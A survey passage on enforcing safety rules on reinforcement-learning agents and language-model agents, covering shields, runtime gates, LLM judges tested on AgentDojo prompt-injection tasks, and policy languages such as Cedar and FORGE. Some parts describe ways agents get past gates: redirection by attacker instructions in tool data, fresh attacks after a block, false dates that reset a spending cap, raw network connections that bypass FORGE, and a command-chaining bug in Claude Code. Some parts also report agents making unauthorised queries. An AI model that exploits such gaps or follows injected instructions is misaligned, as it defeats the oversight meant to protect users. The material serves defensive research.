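Even when an LTL formula describes a safety property, the resulting safety game can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula. Suppose a device receives a series of ten-bit codes, then a signal, then one more code, and must sound an alarm at the next step if and only if it has received that last code before. An LTL formula can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit, and its length grows only with the square of the number of bits. But the device has to remember which of the 1,024 possible codes it has received, and there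 are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of codes.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. Their models included only what mattered for safety, so each shield for which they report a computation time took at most two seconds to compute.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9-by-9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
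| Robot in a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | No violations; one shielded version found the best path |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not without a diver while oxygen is sufficient | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
| 100-litre water tank | Never empty or overflowing, and each valve setting lasts three seconds | Under 1 s | Best controller found sooner |

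The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only data on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

Shields can speed up learning because the agent doesn't spend time trying unsafe actions. In some of the grid experiments, the agent ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. The agent could learn about several actions at once this way. In the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices found the best path.

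When the shield replaces an action, the agent can receive either a penalty for its original choice or the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the learned controller may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

These were small simulated tasks, and the grid shields used exact models. For *Seaquest*, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield on a real vehicle would have to rely on sensors, and perhaps on a neural network that interprets camera images. An error in either could make the shield permit a dangerous action.

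### The model of the environment

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything the environment can do that affects safety. The model can omit irrelevant details and allow behaviour that never occurs. If the small tank's valve can sometimes add 3 units, the original shield fails, because opening the valve at level 1 may raise the level to 4, outside the range from 1 to 3. Adding this possibility to the model leaves no safe action at level 1, so no shield exists for that range. A more cautious model protects against more unexpected behaviour, but it may lead the shield to block useful actions or make a shield impossible.

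Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that shields have rarely been used in reinforcement learning, partly because they were hard to connect to standard software. Their library, TempestPy, removes much of the work of connecting them, but users still have to supply a model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

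TempestPy can use probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. It calculates the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

In one test, an agent crossed slippery ground next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in a fixed direction. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents learned quickly and had few accidents. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. A shield that allowed no risk of capture kept the agent safe, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the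 opponent reliably.

A threshold of 1% risk per action can allow a much higher total risk. Suppose an agent can repeatedly take a shortcut that has a 1% chance of an accident each time, or stop at any time and be safe. Each use of the shortcut meets the threshold, but 100 uses have a 63% chance of causing at least one accident.

Several recent methods learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each unknown transition probability with a set of plausible values and protects against the worst of them. Its shield permits every controller that is safe for all these values and no others. The agent is safe if the true probabilities lie within the sets, which sampling can ensure with high confidence. More data makes the sets smaller, so the shield blocks less.

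For continuous control tasks, calculating the exact set of safe states takes time exponential in the number of state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead uses a learned statistical model of how the system moves. It reports no violations in its tests and proves that the agent remains safe with high probability. *RECREG* (2026) extends shielding to agents based on DreamerV3, which learns a neural-network model of its environment and plans with it. The shield reliably reduced violations while the agents still earned good rewards, but its guarantee requires the learned model's predictions to be well calibrated.

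All these methods need some way to tell which states are unsafe. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that gates over a language-model agent's tool calls resemble shields but often lack both a reliable test for unsafe states and a finite model.

### Learning temporal objectives without a model

An agent without a model could try to learn from experience alone how to satisfy an LTL formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, examine when this can come with a guarantee. With any chosen level of confidence, the agent must find a controller whose probability of satisfying the formula is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The guarantee must hold in every environment, and the number of samples may grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions and with the precision and confidence required.

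They prove that this is possible exactly when the formula is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The level stays above 1 for 100 steps" qualifies, but "the level always stays above 1" does not, even though it is a safety property, because no finite number of steps can confirm it.

The proof relies on pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. In a simple pair, an agent has two buttons. In one environment, each press of the left button leads to a permanent good state with a small probability p, and each press of the right button leads to a permanent bad state with the same probability. Otherwise, the press does nothing. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that always presses the correct button never reaches the bad state, while one that always presses the wrong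 button eventually reaches it with probability 1.

Until the agent sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess. If p is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of seeing one in 10,000 presses. To choose correctly with 95% confidence in both environments, it needs at least about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the agent doesn't know it, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

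A finite horizon removes this problem because very rare events hardly matter over a limited number of steps. A transition with a one-in-a-million probability per step has at most a 0.01% chance of occurring within 100 steps. The agent can ignore the transition if that chance is smaller than the permitted margin.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL objectives and found that they needed many more samples as p decreased. Many such algorithms replace the formula with rewards that depend on an extra parameter. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) explains that the best controller for these rewards is guaranteed to be best for the original formula only in a limit that the parameter never reaches.

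Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. For example, if every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.001, the agent can calculate how many samples it needs. A designer without such knowledge can choose a finite horizon, such as the length of one flight or one working day.

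## Rules for an email and payments assistant

A shield needs a finite model of its environment, and nobody has such a model of everyone an office assistant might email or pay. Ray works out what a gate can guarantee without one. The running example is a language-model agent with one tool for sending emails and another for transferring money. It has to follow three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
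- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed daily cap.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

The gate has to check each action before it takes effect, because nobody can reliably take back an email or a bank transfer.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, because it knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with other inputs (Schneider, *Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000).

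One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks sending in the second. The rule about revoked access has the same form. But the monitor works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that a program may have many. An assistant that can no longer send email might still put a message in a calendar invitation or in the reference line of a transfer.

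A monitor cannot enforce rules that compare several runs, such as non-interference, because it observes only one run. The personal-data rule does not have this problem because it depends only on the text and recipient of each email.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks made before a program runs. Advance checks can enforce exactly the rules that an algorithm can decide for every program, and monitors can enforce more. For example, a monitor can stop a program that is about to overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer, but no algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so.

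A monitor must also be able to intervene in time. In another of their examples, a program announces that it has finished with a shared resource, and the system gives the resource to another program. The rule requires such announcements to be true. If the monitor can't take the resource back, it must decide at the announcement whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can do in general.

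Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules that no monitor can. For example, a system can keep a file's existence secret by rewriting the program so that directory listings omit the file. The system then doesn't have to determine whether the program would have behaved differently if it had seen the file. Similarly, an assistant that never receives personal data can't email it, but it also can't use the data for legitimate tasks.

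### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can suppress and insert actions. In its example, a customer at a market may take apples and pay for them in either order, but must do both. The monitor holds back the first action until the second occurs, then releases them together. The same method can enforce any computable rule about finite runs, by holding back all actions until the run so far complies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the method to programs that never stop, where it can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties.

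Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without that action's result. An assistant might need a payment's transaction number before it can send a confirmation. If the monitor held the payment until the assistant sent the confirmation, the monitor and the assistant would wait for each other forever. *Edit Automata* also covers monitors that must immediately pass on each compliant action. If the program might attempt any sequence of actions, these monitors can enforce only safety properties, even if they can suppress and insert actions.

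### Gates for irreversible actions

Ray obtains a similar result for gates whose rules refer to data such as names and amounts. The gate must immediately allow, block or replace each proposed action. Suppose for now that its checks, such as whether an email contains personal data, are always correct. It can then enforce a set of rules soundly and transparently if and only if the rules form a safety property and the gate can compute, for every finite history, whether a violation has occurred. It does so by blocking each action that would cause a violation. Replacing actions or making random choices doesn't let a gate enforce rules that aren't safety properties.

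"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, and no transparent gate can enforce it. If the assistant proposes a payment and then a confirmation, it complies with the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment immediately. Now suppose the assistant proposes the same payment but then does other work forever and never confirms. At the time of the payment, the gate has the same information as before, so it must allow the payment again. It must also allow every later action, because a confirmation could still follow, and the payment remains unconfirmed. Replacing the payment with a different action would break transparency, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would leave the same problem.

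Ray's formal definition of soundness does not quite support this argument. It counts only violations that a finite record can prove. No finite record can prove a violation of this rule, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound. The argument works if soundness also covers violations that only an infinite run reveals.

A designer can often substitute a safety property with much the same purpose, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The gate can enforce this by blocking the new payment. A deadline such as "every payment is confirmed within an hour" is also a safety property, but it is harder to enforce because a gate can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone waits for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

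### The daily cap

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a separate running total for each recipient on each day. It allows a transfer only if the new total would be at most 100, the cap in this example.

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to Ana on Monday | 0 | 60 | Allow |
| 30 to Ana on Monday | 60 | 90 | Allow |
| 20 to Ana on Monday | 90 | 110 | Block |
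| 10 to Ana on Monday | 90 | 100 | Allow |
| 20 to Ben on Monday | 0 | 20 | Allow |
| 20 to Ana on Tuesday | 0 | 20 | Allow |

The third transfer leaves Ana's total at 90 because no money moved. Totals never need resetting, since each day has its own. The date must come from a clock that the assistant can't influence, or the assistant could start a new total by giving a false date. The gate must also identify recipients correctly. If Ana has two accounts and the gate treats them as two recipients, she can receive 200 in a day.

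Each decision takes one lookup, one addition and one comparison. The rule about revoked access is even simpler, because the gate only has to store whether the user has revoked access.

### Checking whether the rules forbid anything

A gate applies the rules only to actions that the assistant proposes. Before using the rules, a designer may also want to check that they forbid something. A mistake can leave a rule with no effect, for example if the rule blocks transfers only when the day's total is both above 100 and below 50.

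Ray proves that no algorithm can do this check for every set of rules if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. Marvin Minsky had shown that two such counters are enough to run any computer program. One counter can store several numbers at once, as 2³ × 3⁵ stores 3 and 5, and the other provides working space for multiplication and division. For any such program, Ray constructs a rule that carries out one instruction at each action and forbids the action that would make the program halt. The rule forbids something exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a rule forbids anything would solve the halting problem. Enforcing the rule is still easy, since the gate carries out only one instruction per action.

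The check becomes decidable, and is in PSPACE, for a more limited rule language whose counters can only increase. Each recipient, or each combination of recipient and day, can have its own counters, and there can be a fixed number of global counters. A condition can compare one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. Rules can also store a name and test whether a later name is the same, but one rule can't refer to another's counters or state.

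Two simplifications make the check possible. First, a total never decreases, so with a cap of 100, its exact value doesn't matter once it exceeds 100. The checker needs to distinguish only 102 cases, the totals from 0 to 100 and "over 100". Second, recipients don't affect each other under a per-recipient rule. If a sequence of actions breaks the rule for Ana, the actions that involve Ana break it on their own, so the checker needs to consider only one recipient. Ten counters with a cap of 100 still have about 10²⁰ combinations, but a search can go through them while storing only a few at a time.

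This language can express the daily cap and the rule about revoked access. It can also express limits on emails per day, a fixed set of overall budgets, and a requirement to log in before opening a file. It therefore covers many common rules in deployed policy languages. The table gives some rules that it can't express.

| Rule | Why the language excludes it |
|---|---|
| Refunds reduce the day's total | The counter would have to go down |
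| Never pay out more than has come in | Compares two counters |
| No recipient may get more than twice as much as another | Links different recipients |
| All recipients' caps rise when the user turns on "holiday mode" | Makes one rule's limit depend on another rule's state |

Allowing comparisons between counters would bring back the undecidable case. If one counter records payments and another refunds, their difference can rise and fall even though neither counter ever goes down.

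A set of rules forbids something if any one of its rules does, so a designer must check each rule separately to find those with no effect. This check doesn't show whether a rule forbids the right things. For example, a cap of 1,000 would pass even if it should have been 100.

### A fallible judge for personal data

The gate needs a judge, typically another language model, to determine whether an email contains personal data, because a counter can't. The judge reads the proposed email and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless emails.

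For any given miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to reach it. The judge calculates how much more likely the observed information would be for a violation than for a harmless action, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. A judge that sees only a phone number can't tell whether it belongs to a private customer or a company switchboard, so it has to treat both alike. Access to the customer database could reduce both misses and false blocks.

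Ray chooses its threshold with conformal risk control, a standard statistical method that guarantees a limit on the chance of missing a violation. For example, if testers have 99 examples of violations and want to miss at most 5% of new ones, they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is therefore at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any judge and any distribution of scores.

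With only 18 examples, the method calculates 5% of 19, which is 0.95. Because this is less than one, even the lowest score is too high a threshold, and the gate must block everything. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples. If the limit applies to a whole run of 20 actions, the method divides it by 20, because the risks of separate misses add up. The limit for each action is then 0.25%, which requires at least 399 examples. Testers can avoid dividing the limit if they have recordings of complete runs that resemble those in use.

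The guarantee does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything always satisfies it. It holds only on average over the possible sets of examples, so a gate with an unlucky set may exceed the limit on misses. It also does not automatically hold when someone writes inputs to mislead the judge.

### Tests of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Ninety-seven were ordinary user requests, and the other 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The judges received only the instructions, without the emails, tool calls or earlier events that would accompany them in use, so the comparison did not directly test the personal-data rule.

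Judges scored a random violation above a random harmless request 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge, where 50% is chance. Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, reached 81%, and no other judge was significantly better. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. The sample was too small to show that any two judges were equally good.

Ray repeatedly split the items in half to set and test thresholds, which left only 17 or 18 violations for choosing a threshold. With a 5% limit on misses, all 23 gates therefore had to block everything. With a 10% limit, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests, because its threshold was the lowest score among the violations in the sample and one harmless-looking violation was enough to make it block most requests. With a 20% limit, the Gemma gate missed 13.8% of violations,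 but the statistical upper bound on its miss rate was 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that it met the limit.

The 23 judges and four limits made 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of these. In 26, the upper bound on the miss rate was within the limit. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the limit but the upper bound was not.

Missing context may explain some of the errors. The same instruction to send a file to an address may be legitimate if the user wrote it and an attack if it came from a web page. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted data. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and scored both calls equally in the other 108, and a half-billion-parameter judge scored both calls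 equally in every pair.

Judges can also do much better on clearer cases. One test used 60 tool calls written for the study, including violations of the personal-data rule. A gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge and a 10% limit missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls.

### How blocking changes what happens next

These tests treat each action separately, but an agent may respond to a block by trying something else. Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The gate has to keep checking the second assistant's actions after the first block, and it may wrongly block harmless ones. Records collected without a gate would be the same for both assistants, so they can't establish how many harmless actions a gate will block in use.

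Ray therefore ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks in which the data it read contained an attacker's instructions. The agent attempted each task with no gate and with each of two gates.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 70 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 50 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

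The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On 560 office-work tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The more lenient gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant overall.

In a second run of the other 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate. For the more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of these cases may be due to chance, because the agent's behavior varied between runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks in the first run and 38 in the second.

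A gate can use the scores of proposals it has already blocked when it decides whether to block the next one. Ray calculated the effect in a small model in which an assistant makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same low score, but the probability that it is a violation is 60% if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% if it had a low one. A gate that uses the first score can keep the chance of a violation per run at or below 5% while blocking an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A gate with a fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 under the same limit. The calculation requires the probability of each response to a block. For a real assistant, a designer would have to estimate these probabilities by running it with the gate in place.

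## Access-policy languages for AI agents

A gate can enforce an assistant's rules only if they are written in a language it can run. Some languages now used for agents leave out features so that a program can analyse the rules before the gate applies them. Others can express more, but programs can't analyse their rules as fully.

### Cedar

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for deciding who may do what in an application. Each request names a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource (what the action affects). Other facts about the request go into its context. This rule covers the assistant's emails, with the recipient as the resource:

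```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when { context.hasPersonalData }
unless { resource in Group::"approved" };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

Cedar has no general loops or recursion, and its rules cannot store anything or call another service. Rules can search only sets and groups, match text only with simple wildcards, and multiply a number only by a constant. Every decision therefore finishes, usually in time proportional to the length of the rules.

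The surrounding software has to do whatever Cedar can't. To enforce the daily cap on transfers, it must keep running totals and supply the relevant one with each request. It must also determine whether an email contains personal data, perhaps by using a judge. If it doesn't supply that answer, the rule above raises an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores rules that raise errors, so a "permit" rule could then let the email through. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance by rejecting any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute is present.

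### Asking a solver about a policy

Cedar's restrictions let a compiler translate a policy into a formula for an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to handle numbers, text and sets. To check whether two policies are equivalent, the compiler writes a formula that is true of any request that one policy allows and the other blocks. If the formula has no solution, the policies are equivalent. To check whether the assistant can ever reach the payroll file, the compiler writes a formula that is true of any request the policy allows from the assistant for that file.

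In one of Cutler and colleagues' examples, any user of a to-do app may create lists and see the lists they own, but a separate rule forbids interns from creating lists. An engineer tries to merge the two rules into one that excludes interns. The solver returns a request from an intern to see his own lists, which the original policy allowed and the new one blocks.

Groups can contain other groups, so the solver also has to exclude impossible cases, such as two groups that each contain the other. A formula that excludes these cases for all groups needs a "for all" quantifier, which would make the problem undecidable. But a Cedar policy has no loops, so it can refer to only a fixed list of people, groups and resources. The compiler adds the condition only for those, so the formula needs no quantifiers. Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that this analysis is sound and complete.

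Analysis can still be slow in the worst case. Cedar rules can combine any number of yes/no attributes with "and", "or" and "not", so even deciding whether a rule can ever apply is NP-hard. But on three sample applications, checking whether a rewritten policy was equivalent to the original took 45 to 134 milliseconds.

Cedar decides single requests much faster, with a median of 4 to 5 microseconds for a document-sharing application and about 11 for a code-hosting one. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, application developers report typical times below a millisecond. Rego, a more expressive language, took 43 to 81 times as long as Cedar on the sample applications, partly because the search through nested groups had to be written into its policies.

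The solver treats "hasPersonalData" as an attribute that can be true or false, so its proofs don't cover a judge's mistakes. The Semantic Router language includes such judgements in its rules, and it has no loops, recursion or stored state. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the language from choosing models to controlling agents. The language's compiler can decide whether two rules conflict if their conditions are exact or depend on distances between numerical representations of text. If the conditions depend on classifiers, it can only test for conflicts on examples.

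### Recursive rules in FORGE

Cedar considers one request at a time, but some rules depend on how information reached the agent. FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduce, records messages, tool calls and results as events, along with which earlier events each one may depend on. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which ":-" means "if". The following rules prevent anything derived from a particular file from leaving the company:

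```
FromFile(e) :- ReadsFile(e).
FromFile(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromFile(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), FromFile(a).
```

The second rule is recursive because it defines the label "FromFile" in terms of itself. Suppose an agent reads the file, writes a summary and saves it as a note, and a second agent reads the note and drafts an email. The first rule labels the event of reading the file. The second then labels the summary, the note and the email in turn, and the third blocks the email. Without recursion, the policy writer would have to fix the maximum number of steps in advance.

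Evaluating a fixed set of these rules takes time polynomial in the length of the history, because each round of evaluation either adds a label or ends the process, and the number of possible labels is limited. A history of 1,000 events can have at most 1,000 "FromFile" labels, and a label that relates two events can apply to at most a million pairs. The time can be exponential in the size of the rules, however.

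Comparing two sets of recursive rules is much harder, because the comparison has to cover every possible history, however long. Suppose agents delegate tasks to other agents, which may delegate parts of them further. This rule recognises histories in which every delegation has a matching return:

```
Nested(x, y) :- Delegate(x, u), Nested(u, v), Return(v, y).
```

With a further rule for the innermost task, this works like a grammar for matched brackets. Datalog can express any context-free grammar, the kind that describes the syntax of most programming languages, and no algorithm can always decide whether two such grammars produce the same strings. Cutler and colleagues cite the resulting theorem that Datalog equivalence is undecidable. Implication between rule sets must be undecidable too, since two sets are equivalent exactly when each implies the other.

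A gate can thus enforce a recursive policy with little computation even when no algorithm can determine in general what the policy forbids, as Ray found for rules with two counters. Some recursive rules are easier to compare. For example, "FromFile" labels one event at a time, and an algorithm can compare sets of such rules if they don't use "not", although this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking policies for contradictions and redundant rules before use, but note that these checks aren't always complete for recursive policies.

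FORGE's guarantee also depends on a complete record of events. FORGE must intercept every relevant action, but a program can bypass it by opening a raw network connection. The record must also include every real dependency. Nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, so FORGE treats the answer as dependent on every message the model received. Once the file's contents are in an agent's conversation, the rules above block every later external email from that conversation, even if the email is unrelated to the file.

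### FORGE's tests

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
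| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, policy on each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy blocks important actions whenever the agent's conversation contains untrusted text. The other policy checks whether the user requested the action and where details such as the recipient came from, so it can allow a legitimate payment after the agent has read a suspicious web page. This second policy prevented nearly as many attacks as the strict one and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. Both policies ran on the same engine, so the differences came from the rules.

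In simulated airline customer service tasks, FORGE raised the share completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents often corrected themselves after being blocked. The gain for retail tasks was only about one percentage point. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication. Total running time rose by less than 7% and model costs by less than 4%.

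The overhead was larger when agents had to retry. In a system that assesses drug side effects, agents needed a supervisor's approval to query a government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none and still answered every question correctly, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

### Restricting the language an agent programs in

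Another approach lets an agent write its own programs but restricts the programming language. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with Haskell, whose types record what effects a program can have as well as what data it handles. A type checker examines each program before it runs and returns any errors to the model, which tries again.

In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type called "Trusted", and only the function that downloads entries from DBLP can create values of this type. The function that saves an entry accepts only "Trusted" values. The agent's program must also have the type "BibIO", which permits searching, downloading and saving entries but excludes Haskell's ordinary function for writing files. The agent can still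 use any code to sort and filter the entries, but a program that tries to save an invented entry fails the type check.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker may reject harmless programs. For instance, it rejects a program that calls the forbidden file-writing function in a branch that never runs. The guarantee covers only what the types express, so an agent could still save a genuine DBLP entry that has nothing to do with the user's topic.

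Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy for tracking information, which a Haskell library enforces while the program runs. They used AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and forced any sub-agent that read an attacker's text to follow the instructions in it. All 735 attacks on each of four models failed with the policy, compared with 425 to 621 without it, depending on the model. But the policy also blocked legitimate work, and the number of tasks completed fell from 494–558 to 294–351.

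### Translating instructions into rules

Most people who use agents can't write Datalog or Haskell. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 14 of 21 production agent systems let users specify policies. These systems typically accept instructions in ordinary language and rely on the agent's own model to follow them. A language model can translate such instructions into formal rules, but it may omit some of the rules needed. The paper cites AgentSpec, whose automatic translation produced only 71% of the necessary rules.

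*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. One model writes candidate rules. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while a second model judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model revises the rules in response.

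Mondl and colleagues applied this to an 88-rule policy that other researchers had written for an agent that handles medical records. Those researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues report that their own translation covers substantially more of the policy. They then replayed recordings of agents at work. In recordings made with the hand-coded rules in force, Cedar blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs in which someone tried to manipulate the agent.

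These figures don't establish that the translation is accurate. Of the 29 blocking rules triggered, 15 came from the policy, and a model had copied the other 14 from existing program code. Cedar also blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary tasks. A gate that blocked every such attempt would score 100%. The two rules triggered most often apply to all changes and require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation.

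Cedar could not enforce requirements about what the agent says, because it checks only tool calls. It can enforce rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "one patient per session", only if other software supplies the history. Mondl and colleagues leave general rules about the order of actions to future work.

### Correct enforcement of the wrong rule

Software sometimes applies a correct rule incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues describe a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in March 2026. When the agent joined several commands into one line, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands, so a forbidden command later in the line could run. Better engineering or a proof that the software enforces its rules correctly can prevent such errors.

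A gate can also perfectly enforce a rule that doesn't express what its author meant. Checking that a policy captures the intended constraints is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). A solver can compare a policy with another formal statement, but someone first has to write that statement correctly.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) is designed to make mistakes in that statement easier to find. A model translates each requirement into a short condition, which a person or another model reviews. A program combines the approved conditions into the least the policy must allow and the most it may allow, and a solver checks the finished policy against both limits. In the paper's example, a musician wants band members to be able to download her new album. A condition that tests only whether someone has the role "band member" would let members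 of any band download it. Later checks would not reveal the mistake because they all use the same condition.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on 200 requirements, each with a correct Cedar policy for comparison. The method produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, while the same model writing policies directly did so in 132. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19, the solver confirmed that the policy met its limits, but the limits were wrong. In 17 of these, the limits required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy blocks. The test requirements were unusually explicit because a model wrote them from structured specifications, so real documents may be harder to translate. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method with human reviewers.

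## Filters on what a language model says

Policy engines such as Cedar check an agent's tool calls, but many rules concern the text a language model writes. Software can enforce rules about form exactly, usually with little delay. An example is "the answer must be valid JSON", a common format for structured data. Other rules are about meaning, such as "the answer must not contain a program that deletes files". If the model can produce any text, some of these rules are impossible to enforce without error, however much computation the filter uses.

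### Masking tokens with a grammar

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a mask between these two operations. The mask sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. A token is forbidden if no continuation after it could make the text valid.

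A finite automaton is enough to compute the mask for simple formats. Suppose the model must write two digits, a colon and two more digits, as in 14:30. After "14", the mask permits the tokens ":" and ":3" but not "4" or "pm". The automaton has only a few states, so software can list the permitted tokens for each state in advance.

JSON and programming languages need more memory, because brackets can nest to any depth and each opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket. A context-free grammar describes such formats, and its parser keeps a stack of everything still open. For example, the token "]]" closes two lists, so the mask can permit it only if the stack shows two open lists. A simple implementation runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained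 Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

Faster engines do most of this work beforehand. XGrammar, a widely used one, sorts the tokens for each parser state into three groups: always accepted, always rejected, and dependent on the rest of the stack, like "]]". Only the last group needs checking while the model writes. The parser-stack method replaces these checks with an automaton that reads the stack once and returns the whole mask. It computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON, though preparing a complex grammar can take a long time.

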